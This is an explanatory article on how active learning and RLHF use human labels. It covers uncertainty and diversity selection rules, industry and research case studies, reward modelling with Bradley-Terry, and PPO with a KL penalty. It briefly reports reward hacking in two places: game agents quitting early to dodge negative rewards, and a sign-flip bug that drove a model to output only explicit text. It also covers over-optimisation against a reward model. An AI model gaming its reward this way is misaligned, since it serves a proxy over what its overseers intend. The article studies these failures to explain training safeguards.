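# How reinforcement learning from human feedback differs from active learning in labelling pipelines

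## What active learning and RLHF each do with a human label

Active learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) both use human judgement to train machine-learning models. Active learning is a way of choosing which items people label, while RLHF is a way of turning people's judgements into the goal of a model's training. They do different jobs, so a project can use either one, both or neither.

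Suppose a firm has 100,000 customer messages on file and its annotators have time for 2,000 judgements. In one project, the firm wants a classifier that separates refund requests from other messages, so an annotator reads each selected message and marks whether it is a refund request. In another, the firm wants an assistant that answers customers, so an annotator reads a message with two draft replies and picks the better one. Active learning can help the firm choose what the annotators judge in either project, but only the assistant project uses RLHF.

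### The active learning loop

The refund classifier is a case of supervised learning. The firm supplies examples with the right answers attached, and training adjusts the model until its outputs match those answers. The firm could draw 2,000 messages at random and have people label them. In the Stanford lecture slides *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, Truong calls training on a dataset fixed in advance "passive learning". If three messages in a hundred ask for a refund, a random draw of 2,000 contains about 60 refund requests, and annotators waste most of their time on messages that even a crude classifier would get right.

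Active learning replaces the random draw. The unlabelled messages form a pool, and a selection rule (papers call it an acquisition function) scores each one by how useful its label is likely to be. A common rule favours the messages about which the current model is least sure. The cycle, as Settles described it in *Active Learning Literature Survey* (2009), looks like this when applied to the refund project:

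1. Annotators label a small starting set, say 200 messages, and the firm trains a first classifier on them.
2. The classifier runs over the pool, and the selection rule scores every message that still lacks a label.
3. Annotators label the 200 messages with the highest scores.
4. The firm adds the new labels to the training set and retrains the classifier.
5. The cycle returns to step 2 until the budget is gone or the classifier is good enough.

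In practice, active learning projects often stop when the money or time runs out. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language-processing software. Respondents described 33 recent active learning projects with human annotators, of which 39% stopped for this reason and another 30% stopped after a test against a set of trusted labels.

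In active learning, the model's current state determines which examples are selected, and people then label them. Descriptions sometimes reverse this order and say that the human labels determine the selection. Olsson (2009) defines active learning as a supervised method in which the learner controls its own data, so that people label the cases where the model's predictions are still unreliable. Labels affect later selections only indirectly, by changing the model that the selection rule uses.

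In active learning, a new label joins the training set, and, as Settles noted, training usually continues in the standard supervised way. The label "refund request" means the same thing whether the message was chosen for labelling at random or by a selection rule.

Choosing which items to label can still matter a good deal. Settles gave a toy example with 400 points from two overlapping clusters. A simple classifier got 70% of the remaining points right after training on 30 randomly chosen points, and 90% after training on 30 points near its own dividing line. The example is artificial and favours the method. The gap was smaller on a real task, telling baseball posts from hockey posts in an archive of 2,000. After 30 labels, accuracy was 81% with active learning and 73% with random selection.

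### The RLHF loop

The assistant project has no list of right answers. Many replies to an angry customer would be acceptable, and some are better than others, but nobody can write down a formula for "better". Reinforcement learning suits such problems because it needs only a numerical score for each output, called the reward. Training makes high-reward outputs more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and one can think of it as a probability distribution over everything it might do or write. In the assistant project, the policy is the language model that drafts the replies.

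Traditionally, an engineer writes the reward function by hand, and this goes wrong in well-known ways. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention game-playing agents that learned to quit early to avoid negative rewards. They say that in RLHF, people define the objective and refine it as training proceeds. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes the change as replacing the hand-written reward function with a learned model of preferences.

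For the customer assistant the usual loop is as follows:

1. The firm takes a language model that already writes passable replies, normally after supervised training on example replies. This is the starting policy, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference model.
2. The policy writes two replies to a customer message.
3. An annotator picks the better reply. The message, the two replies and the annotator's choice together make one comparison.
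4. The firm fits a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model can then give any reply a score, including replies that no annotator has read.
5. The firm trains the policy to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for departing too far from the reference model.

The firm can stop there, or return to step 2 and collect more comparisons with the improved policy. Outputs from the current version of the policy are called on-policy data. They matter because the assistant changes as it trains, so comparisons between last month's drafts may contain little information about the mistakes it makes now.

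A refund label is the answer the classifier should give for that message, whereas an annotator's choice between two drafts in RLHF is evidence about what people want. The chosen draft may be mediocre. Training aims to make the assistant write replies that would win further comparisons, and good training should make those replies better than both drafts.

Step 4, however, is supervised learning. The reward model learns from recorded choices much as the refund classifier learns from recorded labels, so active learning fits easily into RLHF. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which each pair of candidate behaviours counts as one unlabelled item and the learner selects which pairs to send for comparison.

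The standard RLHF recipe does not use that opportunity. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes its usual form, in which prompts come from a fixed distribution and the two replies are sampled from the supervised model. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a comparison is worth an annotator's time, so an annotator may well have to choose between two nearly identical apologies.

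### Four combinations

If selection and use are separate, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Two research groups have more or less done this, one with a supervised classifier and one with RLHF.

The supervised case resembles the refund project. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe building OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flags text containing hate, threats, sexual material and similar content. Such text is rare, and only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm. To test their selection method, they started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round they scored 500,000 pieces of real user text with the latest model, chose about 2,000 for labelling, and retrained. In one version of the experiment they chose the texts at random, and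 in the other they used active selection.

About 40% of the actively selected texts contained something undesired, against 3.4% of the random ones, or roughly 800 texts instead of 70 in a batch of 2,000. The classifier also improved more with active selection in all eight categories. However, the active strategy combined random texts, texts the model already scored as likely violations, and texts it was close to undecided about, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from selecting uncertain cases and how much from selecting probable violations.

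Results from industry can be harder to interpret. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a Google system for spotting ads that break policy. Google replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with fewer than 500 expert labels on ads that the model tended to confuse. On the easier of two tasks, the larger of two models went from 0.36 to 0.56 in agreement with experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The smaller model's score barely changed. But the switch to active selection coincided with the switch from crowd to expert labels, and the crowd's agreement with the experts on that task was only 0.59, so better labels may account for much of the improvement.

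For RLHF, the cleanest comparison of random and active selection comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), the current policy wrote 16 replies to each prompt. One version of the system sent two randomly chosen replies for comparison. The other kept a set of 100 slightly different reward estimates and sent the pair on which those estimates disagreed most about the likely winner. Both versions then updated the reward model and the policy in nearly the same way. In these runs, a larger reward model trained on real human feedback chose the preferred replies in place of human annotators.

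In one example of the selection, the prompt was to classify the sentiment of a remark about the water content of vegetables as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the reward model learns almost nothing from a choice between those two. The pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral.", which requires the annotator to decide whether the remark is positive or neutral.

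| | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervised training** | Markov and colleagues: moderation classifier, about 2,000 random texts per round | Markov and colleagues: same classifier, about 2,000 texts per round chosen with the help of the model's own scores |
| **RLHF** | Asghari and colleagues: two replies picked at random from 16 | Asghari and colleagues: the two replies out of 16 whose predicted winner is most uncertain |

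The customer-service firm could fall in any of the four cells. Its refund classifier could learn from random messages or from confusing ones, and its assistant could learn from the first two drafts it generates or from a pair that differs in a way the reward model cannot yet judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, by Ji, He and Gu, argues for active selection because human comparisons are expensive and RLHF normally needs a lot of them.

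On-policy data can make the distinction between the columns less clear, because the model's state already shapes what annotators see when the current policy writes the drafts. Active learning also needs a step that ranks the candidates by how much a label would help. *AERO* (2026), a paper on choosing comparisons during training, classes Online DPO as passive even though both replies come fresh from the current policy, which Online DPO uses without ranking them. (DPO, direct preference optimisation, fits the policy to comparisons with a supervised loss and skips the separate reward model.)

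The two rows also differ in where the items come from. The firm already has its 100,000 messages, but the draft replies do not exist until the policy writes them. Active learning has also been tried with generated items, with mixed early results. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang in which a learner generated images of handwritten characters for people to label, and many of the images contained no recognisable symbol. Language models have made the idea more practical. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey, describes active learning as moving from selecting items from a fixed pool towards generating new ones on demand.

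### Similar names, and where the two ideas came from

Two related ideas have names that are easy to confuse. Some researchers use reinforcement learning to learn the selection rule, with a policy that picks items for labelling and is rewarded for the improvement in the supervised model. Others study reinforcement learning in which the agent incurs a penalty for observing the reward, so it has to learn when observing is worth the penalty. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning, where the agent gets feedback on only part of its experience, is closely related to this second problem, and Kaufmann and colleagues count it as a form of RLHF when the feedback comes from people.

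Active learning is older than RLHF. Settles traces learning from queries the learner generates itself to work by Angluin in 1988, and the pool-based version to a 1994 paper by Lewis and Gale on text classification. RLHF in its modern form goes back to 2011, when Akrour and colleagues and, independently, Cheng and colleagues proposed learning behaviour from preferences instead of numerical rewards. They called it preference-based reinforcement learning, and so did Christiano and colleagues in the 2017 paper that many now cite as the start of RLHF. The name RLHF spread in 2021 and 2022. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) credits InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, with establishing the sequence of supervised training, reward modelling and reinforcement learning that the first generation of chat assistants used.

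## How active learning chooses which examples to label

Suppose the customer-service firm now wants to sort its messages into three classes: refund requests, complaints and everything else. Annotators have labelled 400 of the 100,000 messages, and the firm has trained a classifier on those labels. For each of the other 99,600 messages, the classifier outputs three probabilities that add up to 1. The selection rule converts these into a single score, and the firm uses the scores to choose the next 200 messages to label. It recalculates the scores in every round, because the retrained classifier may make a confident prediction for a message on which the old one was uncertain.

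Annotators have to wait while the model retrains. In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) cut off any method that needed more than five minutes per round, reasoning that annotators will wait for about as long as a coffee break. Practitioners seem more patient. Over half of the respondents to the survey by Romberg and colleagues would accept waiting a day between rounds. Only 12% of the projects in that survey used an algorithm to decide when to stop.

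### Scoring uncertainty with one model

Take two messages from the pool. For message A, the classifier gives a probability of 0.5 to refund request, 0.45 to complaint and 0.05 to everything else. For message B, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Three common rules rank them differently:

| Rule | How to compute it | Message A | Message B | Selected first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 1 minus the highest probability; high means uncertain | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
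| Margin | Highest probability minus the second highest; low means uncertain | 0.05 | 0.10 | A |
| Entropy | −Σ p log₂ p over all classes, in bits; high means uncertain | 1.23 | 1.57 | B |

Entropy is zero when the classifier gives one class all the probability, and reaches its maximum, 1.58 bits for three classes, when all the probabilities are equal. Message B comes close to that maximum because every class has a substantial probability. Message A is nearly a tie between two classes, and the margin rule selects it because the margin depends only on the two most probable classes.

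Labelling message A helps to place the boundary between refund requests and complaints, which is useful if the firm only needs each message assigned to the right class. Entropy makes more sense if the firm also wants accurate probabilities. With only two classes, all three rules select the same message, the one whose probability is closest to 0.5.

### Disagreement between several models

A classifier may assign a probability of 0.5 for two different reasons. It may have seen too few messages of that kind, in which case more labels would help, or the message itself may be ambiguous. For example, "This is not what I paid for" could be a complaint or a refund request, and two careful annotators might label it differently however much data the firm collects. More labels remove only the uncertainty that comes from missing data, which is called model uncertainty.

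The firm can measure model uncertainty by training several classifiers that fit the existing labels about equally well but differ elsewhere, for instance because each one trained on a different random part of the data. This method is called query by committee. Settles explains that if two models fit the labels so far but disagree about a message, its label will contradict at least one of them. Committees of only two or three models have worked well in practice.

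Three classifiers might give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that a message is a refund request, while another three all give 0.5. Both sets average 0.5, so a score computed from the average cannot distinguish them. In the first set, the models at 0.9 and 0.1 have learned conflicting patterns, and a label would show which pattern to trust. This disagreement indicates model uncertainty, which the second set does not show because its models all agree that the message is equally likely to be a refund request or not.

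Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, turned this into a score. They started from expected information gain: how much a label would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), averaged over the possible answers. The direct calculation needs an update of the model for every candidate and every possible answer, which comes to almost 300,000 updates for the firm's 99,600 messages and three classes. They showed that the same quantity can be computed from predictions:

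information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

For the models at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average prediction of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit. The individual entropies of 0.47, 1 and 0.47 average 0.65, so the information gain is 0.35 bits. For the three models at 0.5, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. The score is high only when the individual predictions are confident and contradict one another. This rule is called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). Houlsby and colleagues also extended it to comparisons between two items, so it can be used in RLHF.

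Learning about the parameters is only a proxy for what the firm wants, which is a model that handles its mail well. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that BALD does not account for which inputs the model will later have to handle. A message in a language that the firm's customers rarely use might be highly informative about the parameters but not help the model with ordinary mail. The most direct alternative is to estimate, for each candidate, how many errors the model would make on the rest of the pool after training on that candidate's label. Settles warns that this approach may require the most computation, since the model must be retrained for each possible answer to each candidate.

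### Why a batch also needs variety

Houlsby and colleagues' rule assumes that items are labelled one at a time and the model is updated after each label. Retraining a neural network takes too long for that, so projects usually label the highest-scoring items as a batch, as *BatchBALD* (2019) describes. This can waste much of the labelling effort on near-duplicates. For example, if a payment fault leads 150 customers to write almost the same message about being charged twice, and the classifier is unsure about all of them, they would fill three quarters of a batch of 200, although labelling the first few would probably be enough for the classifier to handle the rest.

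Diversity rules choose a batch of messages that differ from one another. A common one, greedy k-center, treats each message as a point in space and repeatedly picks the message farthest from anything already labelled or selected, until the batch is full. The result depends heavily on how distance is measured. *Diversity-Based Active Learning* (2026) finds that distances between the classifier's predicted probabilities work much better than distances between raw features on nearly every dataset. The exception was a dataset on which the classifier performed barely above chance at small budgets, which makes sense because distances between bad predictions carry little information.

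Diversity alone is often not enough, since a diverse batch can cover the whole pool and still consist mostly of easy items. The review *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) cites one case in which a purely diversity-based rule needed exactly as many labels as random selection. Many newer rules therefore combine diversity with uncertainty.

### Google's ad-safety project

The Google system that Krause and Chang describe is a combination of this kind, though it uses no probability score. First, a language model is given a prompt that defines the unwanted content, such as clickbait, and labels a huge number of ads as clickbait or benign. Many of these labels are wrong, and under 1% of ads in real traffic are clickbait.

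The system then groups similar ads into clusters, separately for the ads labelled clickbait and for those labelled benign. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps with a benign one, the model has probably confused the two classes. Within each overlap, the system finds pairs of ads that lie very close together but carry different labels, and human experts judge both. If there are too many pairs for the budget, it prioritises those that cover more of the space. Choosing close pairs locates the boundary between the classes, and clustering keeps the batch varied.

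Google randomly split the expert labels into one part for fine-tuning the model and another for evaluating it. It repeated the cycle until the model agreed with the experts as well as they agreed with each other, or until the model stopped improving. In the experiments, the model always stopped improving before it reached that level of agreement, after six rounds on the easier task and five on the harder one.

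Google trained two models, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters, once on the crowdsourced labels and once on the selected expert labels. The full results, as agreement with experts (Cohen's kappa), were:

| Task | Model | 100,000 crowd labels | 250 to 450 expert labels | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Easier | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
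| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model also improved a lot on the harder task. The smaller one gained almost nothing on either task, but it reached the same scores with a tiny fraction of the labels.

The change in label quality makes it impossible to credit selection alone. That change was even larger on the harder task, where the crowd's agreement with the experts was only 0.41. Krause and Chang say that expert labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowdsourced data reliably. The share of unwanted ads also rose, from about 5% in the crowdsourced data to about 40% in the selected data. Since the evaluation ads came from the same selection process, the scores measure performance on confusing ads, which may differ from performance on ordinary traffic.

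There is no comparison with a model trained on a few hundred randomly chosen ads with expert labels. Such a model would probably have done badly, since 450 random ads from real traffic would contain fewer than five clickbait ads. But a simple filter for likely clickbait might have fixed that without the need to search for the boundary between clickbait and other ads.

### The Federal Reserve's comparison with random selection

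In *LLM on a Budget*, a Federal Reserve Board study, Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) wanted small, cheap classifiers that reproduce the judgements of a large language model. The language model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, acted as a simulated annotator for both the active and the random condition, which kept label quality constant. One dataset held 125,179 public comments on Federal Reserve announcements and rules, sorted by type of commenter. The other held 12,288 news headlines, sorted by whether they pointed to rising, falling or flat GDP.

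Their selection rule adds randomness to least-confidence sampling by drawing an item at random and accepting it with a probability equal to its least-confidence score. If the classifier's highest probability for a comment is 0.95, the comment has a 5% chance of acceptance, and if the highest probability is 0.4, the chance is 60%. The rule still occasionally accepts items the classifier is confident about, which helps if that confidence is misplaced. It also avoids scoring the whole pool in every round.

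On the public comments, a support vector machine (a classifier that draws a boundary between classes) needed 875 labels to reach 90% accuracy with active selection and 2,075 with random selection. Gradient-boosted decision trees needed 1,825 labels with active selection and had not reached 90% after 6,275 with random selection. For random forests, another method built from decision trees, active selection made little or no difference to accuracy on this dataset but a large difference to balanced accuracy, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. They reached 80% balanced accuracy with 1,200 labels under active selection, but needed more than 6,275 under random selection.

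With DistilBERT, a small language model, active learning saved only 10% to 20% of the labels. Luccioli and colleagues suggest that neural networks tend to be overconfident, which makes their uncertainty scores less useful, and that DistilBERT already learns well from random examples. They ran DistilBERT only once per condition and the other models five times, so the figure is shaky. It is still probably the most relevant one for text projects today, because most of the active learning projects in Romberg and colleagues' survey used language models, usually small ones such as BERT, from which DistilBERT derives.

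The comparison also somewhat favours active selection, because it uses only accuracy targets that active selection could reach within the budget. "Accuracy" means agreement with Gemma, so the experiment measures how few labels one model needs to copy another. Human annotators might be less consistent than Gemma.

### Where selection goes wrong, and what to do about it

Active selection makes the labelled set unrepresentative. If 3% of all messages are refund requests but 40% of the selected ones are, the labelled set is useless for estimating how many refund requests arrive. It also gives a misleading estimate of the classifier's accuracy, because the selected messages are harder than average. The remedy in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* is a separate, representative test set chosen independently of the selection rule. This can require many labels when one class is rare. A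 random test set of 300 messages would contain about nine refund requests, too few to measure how many the classifier misses.

The firm can also correct the estimate with weights if it selected messages partly by chance and recorded each message's probability of selection. If a hard message had a 60% chance of selection and an easy one had 5%, each selected easy message should count twelve times as much as each selected hard one. Weighting does not work for a rule that always takes the top 200, because the other messages had no chance of selection, so nothing in the sample can represent them.

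*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) found that using such weights in training as well, to remove the bias, helps simple models such as linear regression but can hurt neural networks. A likely reason is that two errors partly cancel out, and *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), a thesis, helps to separate them. Hard examples make the model's average error look too high, while training on those same examples makes it look too low, because the model has adapted to them. Removing only the first error means the second is no longer offset. A firm that trains a neural network can therefore usually leave its training data unweighted, but it still needs a representative test set.

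An uncertainty rule can also select outliers. A message consisting of half a recipe and a tracking number may sit on the boundary between two classes, but its label is unlikely to help with any other message. As a remedy, Settles describes multiplying the uncertainty score by the message's average similarity to the rest of the pool. Suppose the odd message scores 0.5 for uncertainty and 0.1 for similarity, while a more typical message scores 0.4 and 0.5. The products are 0.05 and 0.20, so the typical message ranks first. An exponent on the similarity term controls how strongly it counts.

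Ambiguous items attract queries for the same reason, and similarity doesn't help to avoid them if they are common. Houlsby and colleagues note that rules based on plain entropy can keep selecting items near the boundary or in noisy regions. BALD avoids this by subtracting the uncertainty that all the models share. Sometimes changing the question works better. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) asked annotators whether TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. In a pilot with one overall question, agreement was very low, at 0.175 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to between 0.4 and 0.5 on a similar measure when they asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively. Ambiguous items can also be useful at this stage. In Romberg and colleagues' survey, 24% of active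 learning users wanted to find difficult examples for their annotation guidelines.

Selected data may also suit the model used to select it better than it suits others. This matters when a firm collects labels with a simple classifier and later replaces it with a better one, because examples near the old model's decision boundary may not be the hard ones for the new model. In Romberg and colleagues' survey, respondents gave this dependence as one of the reasons for disappointing results. The risk may be smaller among simple models, since Gonsior and colleagues found that a small neural network, a support vector machine and a random forest led to similar selections. It is safest to select with the model that the firm intends to use. Otherwise, using a committee of different kinds of model and including some random items in each batch should make the data less specific to one model.

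Labelling random items also helps catch mistakes that the model makes confidently. Hakimi and colleagues describe a sarcastic comment that classifiers trained on three different sources of labels all got wrong, with confidence between 0.88 and 0.94. An uncertainty rule would almost never select that comment, and a committee of those classifiers would agree about it.

### How often active selection beats random selection

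In the largest test so far, Gonsior and colleagues ran about 4.6 million combinations of dataset, selection rule, batch size, model and starting labels, using 92 datasets with stored labels and 3.6 million hours of processor time. Across all the experiments, only the margin-based rules beat random selection, and on most datasets the rules differed by less than 1 percent. The ranking slightly penalises slow methods, because a run that crashed or exceeded the time limit counted as zero. The models were also small and simple, so the result may not carry over to language models.

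Their data also help explain why earlier studies contradict each other. When they drew random subsets of fewer than about 2,000 combinations from their own results, the rules often ranked differently than in the full set. Several earlier studies were smaller than that. Implementation also mattered. Results from two software packages' versions of the same rule, QUIRE, had a correlation of only 44.5%.

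According to *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, the reported performance of random selection varies by as much as 13% between studies that use the same dataset and settings, so beating a single random run is weak evidence that an active rule is better. The review adds that random selection may match or beat active rules when the starting set is very small, the batches are large, or the pool differs from the data the model will later be used on.

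Results also differ by type of data. *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026) shows random selection falling behind on text and tabular data. On one of its image datasets, once there were more labels, random selection stayed close to BADGE, a popular rule that selects for both uncertainty and variety.

In medical imaging, the gains from active learning may come partly from sampling more of the structures of interest. In *nnActive* (2025), where the task was to outline structures in 3D scans, every active method beat plain random selection. But against a targeted random baseline, set to draw 66% of its samples from the structures of interest, only one active method, based on entropy, won slightly more often than it lost. *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) introduced a method with a better average than any of these baselines over 24 settings, though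 the targeted random baseline still beat it in roughly 20% of comparisons. In a separate test of longer training, the new method won 20% of experiments against that baseline, tied 48% and lost 32%.

A good part of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding enough examples of something rare, which a simple filter can sometimes do just as well. The TikTok study is further evidence for this. Before any active learning, Hakimi and colleagues had a language model discard comments that were not about immigration, which cut 277,902 comments to 25,974. They also raised the share of likely hostile comments in the sample that annotators labelled. They then tried four selection rules on four classifiers, starting from 30 labels and adding 50 in each of ten rounds. None of the rules reliably beat random selection. Entropy did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, but only slightly. With human labels,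 its average score over the rounds was 0.658, against 0.647 for random selection. Hakimi and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for an unfiltered pool. Active selection could help much more in OpenAI's moderation experiment, where random batches contained very little undesired text.

### Whether practitioners still use it

In Romberg and colleagues' survey of people who work on language-processing software, 63 of the 120 respondents who had used a computational method to cope with a shortage of labels had used active learning. Only 20% had done so in a 2009 survey, but the samples are not strictly comparable, and the newer one probably overstates adoption because the organisers emailed hundreds of people who had written papers on active learning. Lack of expertise was the most common reason for not using it, at 49%, and 25% had never heard of it.

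Respondents who had used active learning with human annotators were mostly satisfied. They rated 91% of recent projects as successful, but rated active learning as effective in only 67%. Of 33 respondents, 28 would use it again. These ratings are weak evidence of an advantage over random selection, because a firm that labels its data once normally has nothing to compare with. Uncertainty sampling was still the dominant choice, despite decades of work on more elaborate rules.

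The survey closed in January 2025, and language models have since become much better annotators. Hakimi and colleagues found that human labels for 530 actively selected comments cost $44, while GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments for $28, plus about $6 for the filtering. Three of four classifiers performed clearly better when trained on the machine labels than on the 530 human ones, and the fourth performed similarly on both. At that price, labelling all 100,000 of the customer-service firm's messages would cost about $110, so the firm would have little reason to choose which ones to label.

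Older results favoured active learning. *DALL* (2026) cites experiments in which small models with active learning overtook GPT-3.5's labels after a little expert labelling, but GPT-3.5 is many generations old. Some researchers now keep the active learning loop but replace the human annotator with language models. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) combines labels from several small language models and reports performance comparable to human annotation. Luccioli and colleagues also used a language model as the annotator, aiming to make fewer calls to a large model.

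Training on machine labels can make a classifier's uncertainty less useful for finding its errors. In the TikTok study, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels had a confidence above 0.9 in 11% to 30% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A moderation team that reviews only low-confidence cases would therefore miss more of the errors if its classifier was trained on machine labels. Hakimi and colleagues still needed people to label the 1,200 comments they set aside for evaluation.

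## How RLHF turns human comparisons into a trained model

A customer writes to the firm that her new kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The assistant drafts two replies. Draft A apologises and explains how to get a free replacement. Draft B apologises at greater length and tells her to contact customer service. An annotator picks A, which gives the firm one comparison.

The drafts differ because the policy chooses each word partly at random, according to its probabilities. Since the annotator has to read the message anyway, some projects show more than two drafts at once. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues showed four and asked for the best (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). For InstructGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine replies (OpenAI, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, but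 each reply appears in eight of them. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so OpenAI processed all the pairs from one prompt together.

### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number instead of a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In the version that *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes, the model processes the whole text and outputs its score at the last token.

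Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two drafts. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns them into a prediction about the annotator:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way. The difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

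Suppose the reward model scores draft A at 1.5 and draft B at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that the annotator picks A is 0.73. The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. The annotator picked A, so the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31.

| r(A) − r(B) | Predicted probability of A | Loss if the annotator picks A | Loss if the annotator picks B |
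|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, here by raising r(A) and lowering r(B). The strength of this push equals the probability the model gave to the response the annotator rejected. That probability is 0.27 at a gap of 1, 0.73 at a gap of −1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3, so a comparison the model already predicts confidently hardly changes it.

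The formula also allows for annotators who disagree. If 73 out of 100 annotators would pick A, the best-fitting gap is 1, and widening it further would increase the average loss.

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. If the firm adds 10 to both drafts' scores, the gap is still 1 and the loss is still 0.31. The firm could add a different number for each customer message, because annotators only compare replies to the same message. A score of 1.5 for a reply about a kettle and 0.9 for a reply about a bill therefore doesn't show that the first reply is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that only reward differences are "statistically identifiable" (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026).

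Developers set the zero point of a reward model's scores by convention. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward model so that human-written replies averaged 0, and Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's outputs. The choice of zero point doesn't change which reply to a given message scores highest.

All of this is ordinary supervised learning. Liu and colleagues show that if the score is a weighted sum of features, the step reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the two replies' features.

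The firm can also test a reward model the way it tests its refund classifier, by holding back some comparisons and counting how many the model predicts correctly. OpenAI did this with five groups of annotators, training on four groups and testing on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the group they had not trained on, and 72.4% of the choices made by the groups they had trained on.

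### Training the policy

The next step needs messages but no labels. The policy writes a reply to each message, the reward model scores it, and training changes the policy so as to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is a customer message and y is the policy's reply. The first term is the reward model's score. In the second term, π(y|x) is the probability the current policy gives that reply, π_ref(y|x) is the probability the reference model gives it, and the firm chooses β to set the strength of the penalty.

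The second term grows when the policy makes a reply more likely than it used to be. If the policy now gives each token in a 50-token reply 1.2 times its old probability, the whole reply becomes 1.2^50, or about 9,100, times as likely, and the logarithm of that is 9.1. With β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.91, which reduces a reward of 2.0 to 1.09. Averaged over the policy's own replies, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so most papers call this term the KL penalty.

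The firm needs the penalty because its reward model has only learned from drafts by earlier versions of the assistant, and its scores may be badly wrong for very different text. Without the penalty, over-optimisation sets in sooner. Ziegler and colleagues add that the penalty preserves some variety in the outputs. In their style experiments, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, since they had asked annotators to judge only the style.

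"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" describes a coding error that reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training still favoured natural language. Because annotators had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon produced only such text, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

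The reward model scores the whole reply but doesn't show which words to change. Policy-gradient methods therefore work by trial and error, raising the probability of the tokens in replies that did better than expected and lowering it for replies that did worse. The expectation often comes from another network, the value model. If the value model predicts 0.8 for the kettle message and a new reply gets 2.0 after the penalty, the reply's advantage (the difference between the two) is +1.2, and its tokens become more likely. A reply that gets 0.3 has an advantage of −0.5, and its tokens become less likely.

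Early large RLHF systems mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each change. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) gives the quantity that PPO maximises, averaged over all the sampled tokens:

min( ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

The ratio is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the reply. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the objective stops increasing once the token has become 20% more likely. One lucky reply therefore can't distort the policy much, and the firm can safely reuse a batch of replies for several updates.

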